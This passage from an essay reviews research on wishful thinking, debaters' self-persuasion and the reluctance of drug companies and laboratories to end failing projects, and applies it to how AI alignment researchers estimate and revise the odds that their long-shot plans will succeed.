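Most of these experiments used games of chance. In the earliest, from 1951, the psychologist Marks had children draw from packs of cards after telling them what share of each pack were picture cards. Drawing a picture card won the child a point with some packs and lost one with others. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Adults showed the same tendency more weakly. Across 12 adult samples, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by about 2.3. At that rate, if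 40% of people predicted a card when they wanted to avoid it, about 60% would predict it when they wanted it.

The effect disappeared when experimenters asked people how probable the card was or how confident they felt. Over nine samples, the average difference between their answers for wanted and unwanted outcomes was 0.01 standard deviations. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people who know half the cards are marked answer 50%. But when people have to name one outcome at even odds, neither is a better guess, so they may as well pick the one they want.

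Researchers who state probabilities can take some comfort from this, but unlike people drawing from a pack with a known number of winning cards, they don't know the odds. Contests between people are a closer comparison because their odds are also uncertain. In five such samples, people rated the outcome they wanted as more likely by 0.2 standard deviations on average, a small effect that varied widely between experiments.

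In one of these experiments, participants judged which of two people would do better at a ten-round estimation task, and would win $15 if a particular one did. Before the contest started, the prize made no difference to their estimates. When they learned that the person they were judging had won the opening round, they gave the news more weight if that person's victory would win them the prize. Hope may likewise lead researchers to make more of an early success, and long-shot plans often have one.

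In Krizan and Windschitl's own experiment, a trivia contest between teams, people would earn more if their teammate won. They were too optimistic about the teammate's chances in easy categories like fast-food chains, but too pessimistic in hard ones like baroque music. Perhaps they thought about how little the teammate knew of baroque music and forgot that the opponent knew just as little. Alignment is also hard, and researchers who know every weakness of their own plan might underestimate its chances in the same way.

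### Football fans over a season

Few people care deeply about a $15 prize, but Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, studied people who already had strong wishes, fans of American professional football. The researchers asked fans to predict every Sunday and Monday game of the 17-week 2008 season and paid them more for better predictions. The analysis covers the 386 of 728 participants who answered in at least 14 weeks.

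Every week, fans predicted a win for their favourite team at least 60% of the time, but on average those teams won exactly half their games. The fans saw a clear result each week for four months, and at the end they were as optimistic as they had been after four weeks. They did get better at telling the games their team would win from the ones it would lose, even though they still predicted too many wins.

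Fans choose their teams, so Massey and colleagues had to rule out explanations other than wishful thinking. They controlled for the margin bookmakers expected, each team's quality and how well the fan knew the team. Fans were still about 16 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their favourite. Each week the researchers also asked half the fans how much they wanted their team to win, and those who wanted it more were more likely to predict it. This separates wishing from selection much better than comparing fans with other people would, though the researchers did not assign the wishes at random.

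The bias was largest in close games. Fans whose team had about a 50% chance predicted a win around 70% of the time, and at 30% they predicted one about half the time. Massey and colleagues say that such fans see unlikely wins as even bets. But the fans were naming winners, which is the kind of answer that wishing affects most in card games, and a fan could think his team had a 45% chance and still name it. However, the main results also hold for the margin of victory that fans predicted, and breaking ties in favour of one's own team wouldn't explain that. Loyalty might explain it, if fans were reluctant to write down what they really expected. Massey and colleagues think this unlikely, because the bias also extended to teams that fans only liked, and it faded when the result was hardly in doubt.

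The bias is small for fans of hopeless teams, but it may be larger for researchers working on a plan with a 1% chance. The fans could check league tables and published odds, while researchers who disagree about whether a plan's chance is 1% or 30% have nothing like that to consult.

### Wishful thinking about things people fear

Later laboratory work gave mixed results for several years. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work and describes one positive finding that other researchers failed to reproduce, another that appeared in only one of three tasks, and a third study that found nothing. Influential studies had reported that people give too little weight to bad news about their own futures, but critics argued that people who weigh evidence correctly could produce the same results.

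Engelmann and colleagues noticed that nearly all the laboratory experiments offered people something to gain, while most evidence from ordinary life concerned things people dread, like disease. They ran five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 participants at the University of Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for about a seventh of a second and had to say whether it tilted left or right. One of the tilts meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. The answer had no effect on the shock, and accurate answers earned money, so participants had good reason to report what they saw.

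Participants made more mistakes when the pattern was the one that could bring a shock. The same happened in later experiments when the threat was losing money, and the effect was stronger when the pattern was harder to make out. In the fifth experiment, with 600 people, the researchers described the same kind of payment as a gain to some participants and a loss to others. The bias appeared again for losses, but people were slightly pessimistic about gains.

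This is the best experimental support for the hopium charge, since people who work on AI risk also fear what they study and have evidence that is hard to interpret. Some of them may be more prone to the bias than others. Some participants showed it consistently and others didn't, which fits Kulveit's impression that a few people he knows resist it. But participants waiting for a shock could only take comfort in believing that it wouldn't come, whereas a researcher who wants to avert a disaster may fear complacency more than bad news. The participants also didn't need the belief in order to keep working.

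Raising the reward for a correct answer, by as much as 200 times, did not reduce the bias in the first three experiments. In the fourth, participants had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of a hundred dots were red or blue, and could count them. A larger reward did reduce the bias there, among those who responded by working harder and becoming more accurate. Wanting to be right helped only when people had a way of checking. Someone who wants an honest estimate of a long-shot plan is usually closer to the participants in the first three experiments, because looking harder at today's evidence won't show her what a much more capable system will do.

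### Arguing for a side

Researchers also have to defend their plans to funders, recruits and colleagues, which could raise their estimates even if they don't need hope. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 people at four international debating competitions, which randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they estimated how likely certain relevant facts were to be true and how likely their side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion.

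Debaters already favoured the side they had been randomly assigned. They thought facts that helped their side were more likely to be true and its case was stronger, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hearing the other side for an hour didn't remove the difference, and neither did a tenfold increase in the prize for accuracy. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts but just as overconfident about their side's case. This seems to be partly because people work harder on arguments for their own side and then forget to allow for that.

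The debaters' sides were assigned at random, so selection can't explain these results. Most evidence about researchers can't rule selection out, because a researcher has usually chosen her plan. The effect on her could be larger, since she has been gathering arguments for her plan for years and the debaters had only fifteen minutes. It could also be smaller, because her arguments have to survive experiments, unlike the debaters'. In the same study, debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher scores, so believing in a plan may make people better at winning support for it, whether or not it is any good.

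### Entrepreneurs, inventors and patients

People who have staked money or their lives on a long shot resemble long-shot researchers more closely than students guessing cards do. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) asked 2,994 new business owners in the United States about their prospects. Of these owners, 81% put their chance of success at seven in ten or better, and 33% put it at ten in ten. They gave lower odds to other businesses like their own. Poorly prepared owners were about as optimistic as well-prepared ones, which suggests their estimates had little basis.

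This design can't separate the effect of wishing from the effect of selection. People who overestimate their chances by honest mistake are more likely to start a business, just as optimists are more likely to join a plan's staff, so the owners could be too optimistic without any wishful thinking. The owners also had some control over the result.

Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007) came closer to separating the two in *Inventor Perseverance After Being Told to Quit*. They studied Canadian inventors who had asked a review service to assess their ideas and were told to stop. About half kept working, although ideas with such poor reviews hardly ever reached the market. The inventors were more optimistic than members of the public. Because the advice is a reasonable benchmark, the study is good evidence that people persist too long. It is weaker evidence about why, because optimists may be more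 likely to become inventors, and someone who has already put money into an idea may keep working on it to avoid admitting the loss.

Patients in early-phase cancer trials face odds like those in Martin's example of Alan and Bess. In *Unrealistic Optimism in Early-Phase Oncology Trials*, Jansen and colleagues (2011) asked patients to compare their own chances of benefiting with those of other patients in the same trial. On average, they thought they were more likely to benefit than the others, which can't be true of a whole group. Having chosen to enrol doesn't make them right, since the other patients made the same choice, but it may explain the mistake if people who think themselves exceptional are more likely to enrol. Krizan and Windschitl left such comparisons out of their review because people asked to compare themselves with others tend to think about themselves and neglect the others,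 and so can be too optimistic without wishing for anything.

### What AI safety researchers estimate

Surveys of AI safety researchers mostly ask how likely a catastrophe is. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, May 2021) reports replies from 44 of about 117 people at seven organisations or groups. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%, far below the estimates from MIRI's five researchers.

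The difference between MIRI and the others could mean that people absorb the views around them, but MIRI also attracts people who are already worried. Only 27 people named their employer, too few to separate these explanations. It is also unclear whether motives would raise or lower people's estimates of the danger. A researcher who has devoted her career to reducing a danger has a reason to believe it is serious, but if she needs hope, she also has a reason to believe it isn't. She might then overrate both the problem and her solution to it.

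Bensinger later checked his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss caused by unsolved technical problems. In 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did technical or strategy research (58%) gave more than 10% in answer to a similar question. He thought that views had partly shifted since 2017 but also that he should have hedged more. He worked at MIRI, the most pessimistic group, and may have assumed that others agreed with the people he knew.

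*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 AI experts, of whom 111 replied. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Safety researchers and industry engineers each have an obvious interest in the answer their group tended to give. But Field also found that the least worried people knew least about safety research, so some of them may not have encountered the arguments.

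The figures for safety researchers are based on very few people, mostly from one fellowship programme. Every average Field gives for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered. He also randomly assigned participants different passages to read, which varied the arguments they saw but not what they stood to gain from believing them.

More senior people disagree just as much. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control this century. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. The organisers had chosen people who already worked on these risks, so the survey, like AE Studio's, left out anyone who had quit the field because they despaired or felt reassured. None of these surveys asked people how likely their own plan was to work.

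### Targets and results

A public target, such as the four-year goal of OpenAI's Superalignment team, might reveal what researchers thought of their own plans. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

The team ended more than three years before its deadline, so its closure is little evidence of whether the technical plan was sound. It does show that meeting the target depended on OpenAI's continued support as well as on the research.

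However, nobody at OpenAI had published a probability, and MIRI gave no public odds for its unsuccessful 2017 research push. A list of missed targets would tend to look like overconfidence even if everybody had privately given each one a 5% chance.

### Why long shots are so hard to score

Even when a researcher publishes her odds, they are hard to check. Suppose an observer thinks a plan's true chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 30%, and the plan fails. Failure was likely either way, so the observer's confidence in the 1% figure should rise only from 50% to about 59%. A researcher who had claimed 30% could reasonably say she was unlucky.

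Pooling the results of many plans gives only limited evidence of whether researchers' estimates are too high. If researchers gave each of a hundred independent plans a 3% chance, they should expect three to succeed. If the true chance was 1%, they should expect one. But even if 3% was right, there is about a 19% chance that no more than one would succeed, so a single success among a hundred finished plans would not establish whether the estimate was too high. The field has far fewer than a hundred independent plans for aligning superintelligence, and most of them are unfinished.

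Success would be hard to interpret too. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of securing humanity's survival, and humanity has a 30% chance of surviving if the plan fails. Humanity then survives in about 31% of cases, but the plan is responsible in only about one in thirty of those. The people who worked on it would still be strongly tempted to take the credit. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts with the result.

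Many of the people in Bensinger's survey also said that their estimates were unstable or might change if they thought longer. One answered 50% but added that the answer was more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading of the question. To judge whether this person is well calibrated, we would first have to decide which reading of the question the 50% applies to.

### The study nobody seems to have done

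No published study seems to directly test whether alignment researchers overrate their own agendas. Such a study would have to ask for estimates of results that arrive within a year or two instead of estimates of survival. For example, it could ask researchers how likely a certain kind of lie detector, developed on one AI model, is to catch nine out of ten planted lies on another model that its designers have never used. An independent panel could then judge whether it did. Each participant would estimate results like this for their own agenda and several others, anonymously, to reduce the pressure to sound loyal.

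Insiders chose their agendas and also know more about them, so comparing their estimates with outsiders' would not be enough. Training programmes could remove the effect of choice by taking newcomers who have no strong preference between two agendas and assigning them by lottery, as debating competitions assign sides. If the newcomers assigned to the detector later gave it better odds than the others did, and the panel's results showed that the others had been closer, commitment would have made the detector group's estimates less accurate.

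This would still not show that they needed hope. The researchers could test that by changing what people stand to lose. Everyone would work on the same agenda, but a second lottery would promise half of them a year's salary on any other project if they gave this one up. Both halves would see the same evidence, but only the half without the promise would have much to lose by concluding that the plan was hopeless. If the wish to keep going raises estimates, that half should be more optimistic. The researchers would also have to keep questioning people who accepted the offer, since those who stayed would be more hopeful than the group as a whole.

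Such a study would need about 500 participants, four times as many as AE Studio surveyed, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one among debaters if each person answered a single question. Asking each person about a dozen results would reduce that number and give the researchers enough resolved predictions to see whether the hopeful half was wrong.

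## How a team can work on a long shot and keep its numbers honest

Until somebody runs such a study, a team working on a long shot should assume that its own estimate of the odds may be too high. If the team privately believes the odds are better than it tells its funders, this can do harm even if it runs the same experiments, because it will interpret the results using the odds it believes.

Suppose two teams each test the same method for detecting deception in AI systems. A workable method has an 80% chance of passing their test, and an unworkable one has a 20% chance. Before the test, one team honestly puts the chance that the method is workable at 5%. The other has the same evidence but has talked itself up to 50%.

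| Result | Honest team | Overconfident team |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 5% | 50% |
| One pass | 17% | 80% |
| One failure | 1.3% | 20% |
| Two failures | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| Three failures | 0.1% | 1.5% |

Both teams interpret each result correctly, but the overconfident team still gives its method a better chance after a failure than the honest team does after a pass. Each failure divides the odds by four, and the overconfident team started with odds 19 times higher, so it needs two failures to come down to roughly the honest team's starting odds. If another plan has a 3% chance, the honest team should switch after one failure, but the overconfident team will switch only after three. If each test takes eight months, the overconfident team will spend another 16 months on the worse plan. Telling its funders 5% wouldn't help, because they would expect the team to stop after one failure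 and wouldn't know why it hadn't.

### When denial spreads

A team can also arrive at a false number together. In *Groupthink*, Roland Bénabou (2013) asks when one person's refusal to accept bad news makes others more likely to refuse it too. In his model, group members work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it. Each can accept bad news or deny it by ignoring it, explaining it away or forgetting it. Denial feels better for a while, because people enjoy looking forward to a good outcome, but it leads them to keep working when they should stop. Bénabou deliberately leaves out the usual explanation for herding, in which people copy others who may know something they don't.

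In Bénabou's model, people's willingness to face bad news depends on whether colleagues who carry on after it do good or harm. If they do harm, anyone who accepts the news must also accept the damage the others are about to cause. That makes the truth more painful and gives each member a stronger reason to avoid it. He calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

Suppose each member of a team gains 10 units if their project is sound and loses 10 if it is flawed, as long as everyone keeps working on it. If everyone stops, they gain and lose nothing. A fifth of each member's result depends on her own work and the rest on her colleagues'. Then the team learns that the project is flawed. A member who ignores the news wastes 1 unit of effort and causes herself 2 units of loss, so denial leaves her 3 units worse off. But denial also lets her feel hopeful, and each unit she expects to gain gives her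 a quarter of a unit of pleasure in the meantime.

If her colleagues accept the news and stop, she can accept it too and expect nothing, or ignore it and expect 10. Expecting 10 gives her 2.5 units of pleasure, too little to make ignoring the news worthwhile, so she accepts it. If her colleagues ignore the news, they will carry on and she will lose 8 units. She can accept the news and expect that loss, or ignore it too and expect a gain of about 8. She doesn't expect the full 10 because she knows the team always looks cheerful, so she allows a 10% chance that the project is flawed. Expecting a gain of 8 instead of a loss of 8 gives her 4 units of pleasure, which is enough to make her ignore the news. The same people with the same news can therefore settle into realism or denial, depending on what they expect of one another.

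The effect reverses if carrying on after bad news still does some good, as Bénabou thinks it does in team sports and political campaigns. Colleagues in denial then improve a member's prospects, so the truth is less painful and she has less reason to avoid it. He calls this useful kind of shared optimism group morale. He compares the value of carrying on with that of the alternatives. If a team's plan is harmless, has a 1% chance of success and can't be swapped for a better one, the team may need only morale. The same team is in danger of groupthink if a better plan is available or a company is likely to rely on its detector.

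Denial spreads most easily in close groups whose members share a fate and have few ways out, and Bénabou extends this to problems that nobody can escape, such as global warming. AI risk is similar, since a researcher who quits the detector team will still live in a world that may depend on the detector. Leaders have the most influence in his model. A manager's mistakes can put workers out of a job, while workers' mistakes do the manager little harm, so workers tend to copy the manager's realism or denial.

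Bénabou also explains why a group should protect dissent before bad news arrives. Once it arrives, everyone may prefer not to listen to the person who repeats it. But members who know they would have ignored bad news can't fully enjoy good news either. On average, a group whose denial does harm is better off if it commits in advance to hearing dissenters, for example by protecting whistleblowers or appointing a devil's advocate.

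This is a theory, and when Bénabou wrote it, no one had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm. He relied on case studies, such as the official investigation of the *Columbia* space shuttle disaster, and on research into the 2008 financial crisis. In one study he cites, managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the bubble. They seem to have believed in what they were selling, but this doesn't show that they got the belief from one another.

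### Ending drug projects

Pharmaceutical companies have long worked on projects that will probably fail. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Large companies usually had other drugs on the market and more in development, while small ones often had only one or two candidates.

Within two years, small companies moved 61.4% of their cancer drug candidates from Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, to Phase II trials, which also test whether a drug works. Large companies moved 45.3%. The small companies' drugs then did worse. On average, tumours shrank in about 6% of their Phase II patients, compared with 12% for the large companies. Within three years, 13.6% of the small companies' Phase II candidates reached a large Phase III trial, compared with 34.9% of the large companies'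 candidates.

Guedj and Scharfstein think the managers of small companies were reluctant to end their only project because they would lose their position or the value of their specialised skills. In a large company, the decision-maker chooses among many drug candidates and has no special reason to favour one. Small companies with plenty of cash were the least selective. They moved 31 candidates (75.6%) into Phase II, and only one of them reached Phase III.

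The evidence doesn't support the explanation that small companies were reasonably taking bigger risks for bigger prizes. Differences in novelty and market size didn't explain the gap, and the seven drugs that small companies launched sold less on average than the large companies' drugs. Other explanations are harder to rule out. Large companies may run trials better because they have more experience. Guedj and Scharfstein also say that the managers' attachment could be excessive optimism, so we can't tell from their figures whether a manager is protecting her job or sincerely believes in her drug.

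Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, argue that the main obstacles to ending projects early are behavioural and organisational. They want companies to reward good decisions instead of good outcomes, and to drop targets for moving projects forward or balance them with checks on quality. They also want staff to learn how their early decisions turned out, which few people in AI safety ever do.

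In *Accepting R&D Failure*, published in The Medicine Maker, Dennis Lendrem describes a 1990 meeting where his company had to decide whether to apply to test a drug in people. The data did not look great, but the argument for applying immediately was that another toxicity test would cause delay and might produce more negative data. A deception-detection team that postpones a hard test because it might fail is avoiding bad news in the same way. Lendrem also blames the industry's push for speed. Companies ran development tasks in parallel to bring successful drugs to market sooner, but most drugs fail, so companies also spent more on each failure before they noticed it.

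There is less evidence that stopping projects early works than that stopping them late is common. *Torching the Haystack* (2013) uses company data on costs and risks to calculate that ending weak projects quickly would save time and money, but it did not test the policy in a trial. In *终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?* (2015), a post on a Chinese virology forum, ipsvirus objects that such rules would have ended the development of some of the most successful drugs in history. According to the post, the first animal model for statins showed no effect and Prozac failed its first Phase II trial. Helga Drummond's *Knee deep in the big muddy* (2015) describes oil drillers in Libya who received orders to stop after seven fruitless years. The rig superintendent drilled another ten feet for luck and found one of the world's largest oil fields.

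Stories like these are memorable because somebody won, and they leave out everyone who kept drilling and found nothing. Suppose a hundred teams have plans with a 5% chance each, so that five are workable, and every team stops if it fails the detection teams' test. On average, the teams would drop 76 unworkable plans and one workable plan. If those 77 teams could all start new plans with the same 5% chance, about four of the new plans would be workable and three of those would pass the test, so the field would gain three workable plans and lose one.

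But alignment may not have 77 more plans as good as the first. If the best alternative has a 0.5% chance, a team whose plan has just fallen to 1.3% should carry on. A stopping condition for a long shot should therefore compare the plan with the best alternative, so the team needs honest estimates of other people's plans as well as its own.

### Paying people to stop

X, the laboratory where Google's parent company Alphabet develops radical inventions, rewards teams that end their own projects. They go on stage for applause and receive bonuses and a holiday, according to X's head, Astro Teller (2016), in *Celebrating Failure Fuels Moonshots*. Team members can then start something new or join another project. A separate group looks for reasons each new idea won't work. Teams also choose their own quarterly goals, which they should expect to reach about one time in ten.

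Teller once took temporary charge of a project with about 30 people, who prepared a thick document on whether to continue. Without having read it, he asked who would spend the next 18 years on the project if necessary. He raised his own hand, but nobody else did. Three hours later the team told him the project was good but not great and they should end it. He thinks that if he had said so first, they would have felt he was firing them.

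He admits he could already tell where things were going, so the team may have been responding to him. His question also measured the team's devotion more than the plan's odds. In a laboratory where people fear for humanity's survival, everyone might raise a hand for a plan with a 1% chance of success, even if a plan with a 3% chance was available.

Project Foghorn, which made fuel from seawater, had a better test, which was whether X could sell the fuel at a price competitive with gasoline within five to ten years. The chemistry worked, but Greentech Media's *How Google Is Using Moonshots to Solve Climate Change* reports that the team had expected a cost of $5 to $6 a gallon and after two years found it was closer to $15. Gasoline had meanwhile dropped to around $3. The team's pride in the chemistry couldn't change those prices. Long-shot safety plans seldom have a measure as clear as a price,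 but a detector team could name a catch rate that its method must reach by a certain date on a model the team has never used.

Ending projects hurts, even with the bonuses. The Fortune article *Alphabet's Moonshot Factory Executive Talks Failure and Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes a yearly ritual at X, based on the Mexican Day of the Dead, for people whose projects hadn't worked out. Obi Felten, an X executive, remembered "a lot of tears" at the first ones.

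Nearly all of this comes from the company itself, and nobody has compared X with a similar laboratory that doesn't reward stopping. According to DLD's *Radical Innovation*, Teller estimated in 2025 that X had evaluated about 2,000 ideas in 15 years, and he spoke of bets with a 1% chance of success. His main evidence that the method works was that Alphabet kept paying for it. X does publish some of its failures. *Worth a Shot* (Forkin, 2025) reports that an approach to nuclear fusion won't work and describes discoveries that may help other researchers. But X can also promise people another job, which few small safety organisations could do. Teller thought that all but one or two of the 30 people on the project he closed were still at Alphabet.

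### What a safety team could adopt

A team can write down its odds before it starts, but it should also write down how likely a workable plan and an unworkable plan are to pass each test. Otherwise it can keep its original 5% and revise those pass rates after a failure. If the honest team fails and then decides that workable methods would have passed only half the time, its estimate falls to 3.2% instead of 1.3%, just enough to justify staying with its plan when the alternative has a 3% chance. The drug studies and X's account don't isolate the effect of writing down odds. The football fans stayed optimistic despite making weekly predictions, so a written record probably helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Few people like seeing a 5% estimate in a shared file, but they don't need to look at it between reviews.

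Estimates from outsiders have somewhat better support, since the service that told Canadian inventors to stop was usually right. But many inventors ignored it, so a team should decide beforehand what it will do if outsiders disagree. Outsiders may also misunderstand a new method, and a researcher who hears "2%" from three strangers may lose heart before she finds out why they doubt it. Asking them which step they doubt would help. X asks its own staff for something similar. They predict, under their own names, why a project will fail, and colleagues vote on the predictions. Teller said the hard part was protecting people who were brave enough to write one.

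The strongest evidence is for having someone other than a plan's advocates decide whether it continues, because large drug companies do roughly that. Most of the small companies in Guedj and Scharfstein's study had an alliance with a large one, but the alliance made very little difference to how readily they moved drugs forward. An outside partner may therefore help little if it also wants the project to succeed. Even an independent judge can damage morale, because people resent having their project ended by someone who has never worked on it. A laboratory could give its teams a few weeks to reach their own decision before the judges meet, so that they keep some of the ownership that Teller values.

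A laboratory can also run several plans at once, so that its members can expect their own plan to fail without expecting the laboratory to fail. Ten independent plans with a 5% chance each have about a 40% chance of producing at least one success. But the plans may share an assumption. For example, all ten might need current training methods to work on much smarter systems. If there is a 10% chance that those methods will work, and each plan has a 50% chance if they do, then each plan still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is only about 10%. Someone has to look for shared assumptions, because ten separate teams may never notice that their plans all depend on the same one.

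Large drug companies have both many candidates and separate judges, so the study can't show which of the two helps more. Having many plans doesn't comfort everyone, since some people want their own idea to be the one that works. It helps if pay and job security don't depend on which plan wins, because a team then risks much less by saying its own plan has a 1.3% chance of working.

### Reassessing in public

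MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research that had most excited its leaders. In a summary on LessWrong, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares, who defined failure as neither he nor Yudkowsky having enough hope in the work to keep it as their main effort. Lack of money didn't force MIRI to admit this, since it reported that its funding was good and that it wasn't running a fundraiser that winter. The cash-rich drug companies, by contrast, pressed on most often.

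But the measure was the leaders' own hope, not a result they had agreed on in advance, so an outsider can't tell from it whether MIRI stopped too late or too early. Written odds from 2017 would also have shown whether its leaders had been too hopeful at the start or had made a reasonable bet that lost. MIRI (2024) later said that it should drop any belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong, even one that people consider typical of MIRI. This is easier for an organisation than for its staff. One reader of MIRI (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum praised its humility but wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could switch to policy. They stood to lose skills that belonged to the old project, which is what Guedj and Scharfstein think kept small drug companies going.

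John Wentworth described his research strategy in a 2021 post called "The Plan" and published an update in each of the next three years. Yearly updates provide the regular review that a long shot needs. They also let readers compare a researcher's current views with earlier ones and notice if the researcher has dropped a reason without saying so. They don't replace an outside judge, since the researcher is still assessing their own plan.

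Public reassessment puts a team at a disadvantage to groups that never state their odds and so have nothing to retract, because critics can quote an admission of failure for years. Funders could reduce this disadvantage by asking every applicant for past estimates and results, including those that turned out badly.

### Honesty towards followers

Yudkowsky refuses to lie to keep people's spirits up, and a more hopeful leader has a practical reason to refuse too. Suppose the leader of the honest team announces a success after every pass and after half of the failures. Members who know this habit can't tell which successes are real. A real pass should raise their estimate from 5% to 17%, but her announcement raises it only to about 7%. She has made bad news less discouraging, but good news from her is now much less encouraging too. Members who don't know her habit will believe 17% even after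 those failures, and may turn down better work as a result.

MIRI's (2024) policy is to be candid with the public. Several people advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic to protect MIRI's credibility, but MIRI chose to give its full message and accepted that some people might stop inviting it. It claims that many people at more pragmatic organisations agree with it in private but water the message down in public. It also thinks that audiences notice manipulation, and that only the full message will persuade governments to halt the development of frontier AI. Part of MIRI's case is therefore tactical, so someone who expected a softer message to work better would need another reason to be candid.

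An honest estimate can still be wrong. One reader of the policy welcomed its honesty but put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20%, and thought that several people at MIRI put it above 80% without a global pause. That reader complained that MIRI seldom made new predictions that anyone could test before the catastrophe. Another replied that scientists can forecast the climate in 2100 without knowing next month's weather. A third answered that climate forecasts also cover 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be before then. A leader who tells followers that a plan will probably fail should also tell them what she expects to see next year, so that they can check her pessimism.

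There is still a case for measured reassurance. In Bénabou's model, shared optimism can leave a group better off when the work is worth doing even after bad news but each member gets too little of the benefit to do it. A leader who keeps everyone cheerful might then get people to do useful work that they would have skipped had they known the real odds. But pay or a promise to colleagues could also motivate them, without a false belief, and the experiments on encouragement found little gain in performance.

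Leaders can often reassure people without misleading them. After a failed test, the honest team's leader can truthfully say that one in five workable methods fails this test, that the team ran the experiment well and that their jobs are safe. She can't say that the odds are the same as before. She may also choose when to discuss the odds, but recruits need to know them before turning down other work, and anyone who helps decide what to publish or whether to switch plans needs to know them when making that decision. A member who would rather not hear the odds every week can leave those decisions to a colleague who has looked at them.
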